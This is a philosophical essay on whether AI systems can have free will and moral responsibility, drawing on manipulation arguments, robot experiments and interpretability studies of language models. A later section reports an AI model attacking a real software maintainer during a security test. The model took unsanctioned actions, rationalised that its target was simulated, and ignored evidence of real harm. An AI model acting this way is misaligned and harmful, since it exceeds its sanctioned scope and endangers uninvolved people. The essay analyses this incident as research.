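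One reply is that being designed does not excuse an agent. The philosopher Michael McKenna suggests going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. If we start by thinking that an ordinary person in a deterministic world might be responsible, we can use the similarity between neighbouring cases to conclude that Plum might be responsible in the others too. Fischer makes this easier to accept by distinguishing responsibility from blameworthiness. A programmed Plum could be responsible for the murder even if his history makes him less blameworthy. The designers may also be responsible, since two people can both be fully responsible for the same murder.

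Another reply is that design differs from an ordinary upbringing. Parents shape a child's values but usually leave the child able to question them later. Fischer and Ravizza require agents to make the mechanism that produces their actions their own, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. An agent under moment-to-moment control may never get the chance to do this. Some philosophers also think it matters that the neuroscientists use Plum for their own purposes. Pereboom answers that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine formed by chance produced the same states in him.

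The appeal to upbringing may explain why Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, but it doesn't show that Ernie isn't. He had a normal childhood and could question his values as much as anyone, although Diana foresaw every revision he would make. A compatibilist who would hold an ordinary person in Ernie's universe responsible should probably hold Ernie responsible too. Diana's plan is one way for the past to determine what he does, but it leaves him with the same abilities as everyone else.

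If so, being programmed by engineers would not by itself excuse an artificial agent that had those abilities. The dispatch program doesn't have them. It can't examine or reject the rule that it should save as many people as possible, and it couldn't even if the rule had come about by accident.

### Could an artificial agent be responsible?

Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. This makes his definition easy to apply, but it does not address the objections of Pereboom and other incompatibilists. Philosophers who have asked whether an artificial agent could really be responsible usually require more than correct operation.

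Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that artificial agents can be morally accountable without being responsible. An accountable agent is the source of a morally good or bad action. Responsibility also requires certain mental states, which they think artificial agents lack. They compare such agents with search-and-rescue dogs, which can do good without being responsible for it. When an artificial agent does harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without thinking that it deserves blame.

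List reports that Floridi and Sanders still think these agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are "interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive". The fixed dispatch program is not adaptive in this sense, because experience never changes its rule, so it wouldn't even count as accountable. A version that learned from each night's results might. Accountability of this kind marks a useful difference between a faulty valve and a system that has changed its own rules in ways its makers didn't choose, even if a critic could say that it is only a name for being the part that needs repair.

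Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that artificial agents could be responsible in principle but that none is yet. A moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons, be autonomous, and have states such as beliefs and intentions, but it need not be conscious. Gudmunsen thinks a machine could meet the first requirement by relying on the moral judgement of others, but that this reliance would prevent it from being responsible. Systems that people design are generally not autonomous, though some kinds of design may be exceptions. The most promising solution, in Gudmunsen's view, is to let artificial agents evolve, as humans did, until they respond to moral reasons that they did not take from a designer.

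It isn't obvious that evolving an agent's values instead of designing them would make it autonomous. An evolved agent doesn't choose its starting values any more than a designed one does, and engineers would still set up the environment that selected them. Diana could have produced Ernie by arranging millions of years of evolution instead of a single zygote. The proposal works best if another agent's plan for one's values undermines autonomy, but Pereboom's accidental machine is meant to show that the presence of such a plan is irrelevant.

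List does not require an agent to have a special origin. He thinks moral responsibility requires free will, and his definition of free will includes alternative possibilities, so he rejects Frankfurt's conclusion. But he does not think free will is sufficient for responsibility. Great apes plausibly have free will by his definition, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. An AI system might be in the same position.

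List compares AI systems with companies, which are also artificial agents. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that companies are morally responsible for what they do because they act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms. List agrees that companies can have free will, but bases this on his own three conditions. The comparison is helpful because founders design companies for a purpose, and people still blame a company for what it does. However, a company consists partly of people who can recognise a moral reason and argue for a change of policy. An ambulance service has staff who can do this, but no part of its dispatch program could.

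## Do present AI systems consider alternatives before they act?

Anyone who reads the dispatch program's code can see that it scores two options. Most present AI systems are too complicated to understand this way, so researchers look for evidence in what the systems compute, write and do. Evidence of one ability is not necessarily evidence of another, because a system might represent several options without weighing them against each other, or weigh them without responding to moral reasons.

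### A robot that simulated its moves

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that simulated the results of its possible moves before making one. A second robot stood in for a human and drove towards a virtual hole that it could not detect. Every half second, the first robot's software simulated what would happen to both robots after each of about 30 moves. The simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 moves for ten seconds each.

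Winfield and colleagues use a simplified example with only four moves to explain how the robot chose. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and may bump into the human before she reaches the hole. The robot has to compare its moves to apply this rule, because a danger rating of 4 is the best result only if the other moves are worse.

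When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was heading for the hole, the first robot always drove over and turned it aside. Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the first robot saved both of them three times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) described one of the failures on a blog as "really great dithering".

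The robot was still simulating about 30 options twice a second when it dithered, so a lack of options wasn't the cause. It tried to rescue both robots in danger at once because its scores favoured neither, and it started every comparison afresh, without committing to a rescue it had already begun. The dispatch program would not have this problem, because McCarthy's formula for choosing also settles ties. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for ties because they thought ethical considerations, not engineering ones, should determine it. But since the robot could reliably save one other robot, even an arbitrary rule would probably have saved more of them.

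Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful rescues to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at the same moment, so the simulation sometimes detected danger to one robot first, and the rescuer set off towards that robot. The situation therefore differed slightly in each of the 33 runs, so they don't show that the rescuer could have acted differently in any one of them.

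The robot was clearly designed to represent and weigh options, but it responded to moral reasons only to the extent that its danger scores reflected them. It would have ignored a promise to one of the other robots, as the dispatch program would.

### Planning in language models

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the software that runs it picks one. Nobody writes a list of options for the model. If a dispatcher asks whether to send an ambulance to address A or address B, the model might give "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" 0.7. These probabilities rank the two answers, but we can't tell from them whether the model represented what would happen at either address.

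Researchers have looked for representations of the future mainly in simple writing tasks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to write something suitable beforehand. Being able to predict the later word from the model's internal activity isn't enough, because someone could also predict many future outputs of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although the program plans nothing.

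One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", the model has to anticipate the word that follows. They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". They then changed the internal features that represented the planned word. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. The representation of "accountant" therefore helped cause the model to write "an".

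Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen recount an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku received a line ending in "grab it" and replied with one ending in "starving rabbit". Features for candidate rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the experimenters changed these features, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

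Results for other models are mixed. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found that they seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to produce the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing activity at the line break could alter the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested still smaller models and found no sign of a rhyme planned at the line break in 8,640 lines. It concludes that such planning was "not recovered" in those models, not that the original finding was wrong. Planning seems to increase with model size, so these results probably underestimate how much the largest current models plan.

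A model can also plan one word without comparing it with others. The Qwen-3 model that wrote "an" had already represented "accountant", but it may not have considered any other profession. The candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to a list of options, but two candidates can be active together just because both fit the rhyme, without the model weighing how each would affect the poem. None of these experiments involved a moral choice.

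### Weighing options in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader can see which options the text mentions. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) grades this kind of reasoning on 1,000 moral dilemmas, in which an AI system either advises a person or has to act by itself. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed them.

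Each criterion belongs to one of five groups. The "helpful outcome" criteria concern whether the reasoning clarifies the available actions and their consequences. The "logical process" criteria concern whether it weighs conflicting considerations, and the "harmless outcome" criteria concern whether it avoids recommending anything illegal or harmful. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of criteria each model satisfied in these groups.

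| Model | Helpful outcome | Logical process | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-high | 67.6 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 29.4 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 61.2 | 65.1 | 83.9 |

All five models did well at avoiding harmful advice, but they differed widely in how much they explained their reasoning or weighed the options. A model can therefore make an acceptable recommendation while showing little comparison of the alternatives. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote only that it should give a balanced analysis, while a smaller Qwen model set out possible solutions and their consequences.

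These scores are for models from 2025, and they partly measure how much a model writes down. Longer reasoning meets more criteria, and in several families a smaller model beat the largest one, perhaps because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. For models whose developers don't release the full reasoning, such as GPT-5, the benchmark usually grades a summary, which may leave things out. Because the dilemmas generally present two possible actions, the benchmark is better at measuring whether a model weighs the options it receives than whether it finds new ones, such as asking a neighbouring town for its spare ambulance.

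Written reasoning may also misdescribe how a model reached its answer. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it instead described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model gave that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers becomes part of its input and can influence what it does next, but can still omit other influences on the answer. In *MoReBench*, the quality of a model's reasoning was only moderately correlated with that of its final response (0.47 after correcting for length, and 0.21 without the correction), and neither correlation was statistically significant.

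### What rerunning a model shows

Experimenters can rerun a language model from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. What they learn from the reruns depends on which conditions they keep the same.

Suppose a language model replaces the dispatch program and gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the ambulance to A if the number is below 0.3. It draws 0.45, so the ambulance goes to B. If we run the model 100 more times with new random numbers, the ambulance will go to A about 30 times. This *fresh sampling* shows that the prompt alone doesn't fix the choice, but not that the system could have chosen A from its complete state, since that state includes the random number and 0.45 always leads to B.

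We could instead replay the run with the same random number and change one input. Suppose we add that a dispatcher promised the person at A that help was coming, and the probability of A rises to 0.5. With a draw of 0.45, the ambulance now goes to A, so the promise would have changed the decision that night. With a draw of 0.8, the ambulance would have gone to B with or without the promise. With three or more options, the result can also depend on the morally irrelevant order in which the software assigns ranges of numbers to the options.

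We can measure how much a reason matters in general by sampling many times with the reason in the prompt and many times without it. Adding the promise raises the share of trips to A from 30% to 50%.

| Test | Kept the same | Changed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | The prompt | The random numbers | How often the model makes each choice |
| Replay with one changed input | The random numbers and the rest of the prompt | One input | Whether this particular run would have ended differently |
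| Changed reason, many samples | The rest of the prompt | One morally relevant fact, and the random numbers | How much that fact affects the choice overall |

A change in behaviour does not by itself show that a model is sensitive to moral reasons. When a model writes thousands of tokens before it acts, even a trivial change of wording can redirect its reasoning. Experimenters therefore also need to test changes that should make no difference, such as the colour of an ambulance in the scenario. None of these tests shows whether the model compared its options, since a lookup table with separate entries for cases with and without a promise could produce the same results.

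Porter (2024) argues in *Moral Agency in Silico* that a deterministic language model can have free will in the compatibilist sense, based on how it responds when the reasons for a choice change. Porter set the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its token choices, to zero so that it would always give the same answer to the same prompt. Porter then added facts to moral dilemmas, such as personal relationships and social pressures, and reports that the model adjusted its choices. The hypothesis would have failed if the answers had never changed. This standard is too easy to meet, because a model that gave in to social pressure would pass even when it should have resisted.

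### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off.

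Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They resumed the task in a simulation from a summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the model was on the real internet. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample.

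Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about the attack separately, using the same edited summaries. Once they had added about four statements, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When they combined the 16 statements with an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 samples.

The model could therefore stop in these conditions, and it usually did when instructed to. The fact that explained why it should stop had no visible effect on its own. Perhaps the model doubted the information about the maintainer in the summary, but its answers to direct questions suggest that it could draw the right conclusion from the same information. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

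This makes it hard to apply Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires a responsible agent's own mechanism to recognise moral reasons and be able to act on them. Mythos 5 recognised the reason when it answered questions. If the same mechanism answers questions and continues tasks, it recognised a reason that it didn't act on. If the mechanisms differ, the model's answers reveal little about the one that produced the attack.

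Across the models that attacked in these replays, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so in many runs the model never weighed that harm in its written reasoning. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model they compared. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is to complete the task. If they are right, the model was defending a course of action it was already following rather than choosing one.

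A model can also refrain from an attack for non-moral reasons. In a second study, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to carry an attack on an outsider through to its last stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.5 in none. But when GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero therefore doesn't show that it was sensitive to the harm, and it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

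Anthropic's later models attacked far less often, and Opus 5.5 never did. They were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's results are also harder to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated.

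### Martela's two agents

The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents based on language models already have free will in a functional sense, because they have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. These are essentially List's three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes Martela's two cases: Voyager, an agent in the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. Martela says we have to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict their behaviour.

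This argument is about how best to explain these agents, and it doesn't measure how they decide. A fictional drone can show what List's conditions imply, but it isn't evidence of how a real drone works. Voyager is a real agent, and describing it as choosing between options is helpful, but that doesn't show that anything inside it represents more than one option. By List's standard, that description also has to explain Voyager's behaviour clearly better than one that doesn't mention choice. To measure this, researchers would have to compare how accurately the two kinds of explanation predict what an agent does in new situations.

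AISI's replays suggest how such a comparison might go. Once the summary contained several of the added statements, someone who expected Mythos 5 to act on its own answers about harm would usually have predicted wrongly, while someone who assumed that its goal was to finish the task would have predicted correctly. Both would be treating the model as an agent that makes choices, so the result doesn't refute Martela. But a simpler rule, that the model continues the plan in its summary unless the summary forbids it, predicts the model's behavior about as well without mentioning goals or choices, and List counts such explanations against free will. The rule covers only this situation, though, and nobody has a comparable rule for everything a language-model agent does.

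Martela considers free will one of the key conditions for moral responsibility, though not a sufficient one, and infers that responsibility may move from developers to the agents themselves. The behaviour of Mythos 5 is a reason for caution about that inference, because even if the model chose to attack, it attacked despite judging that this would harm someone.
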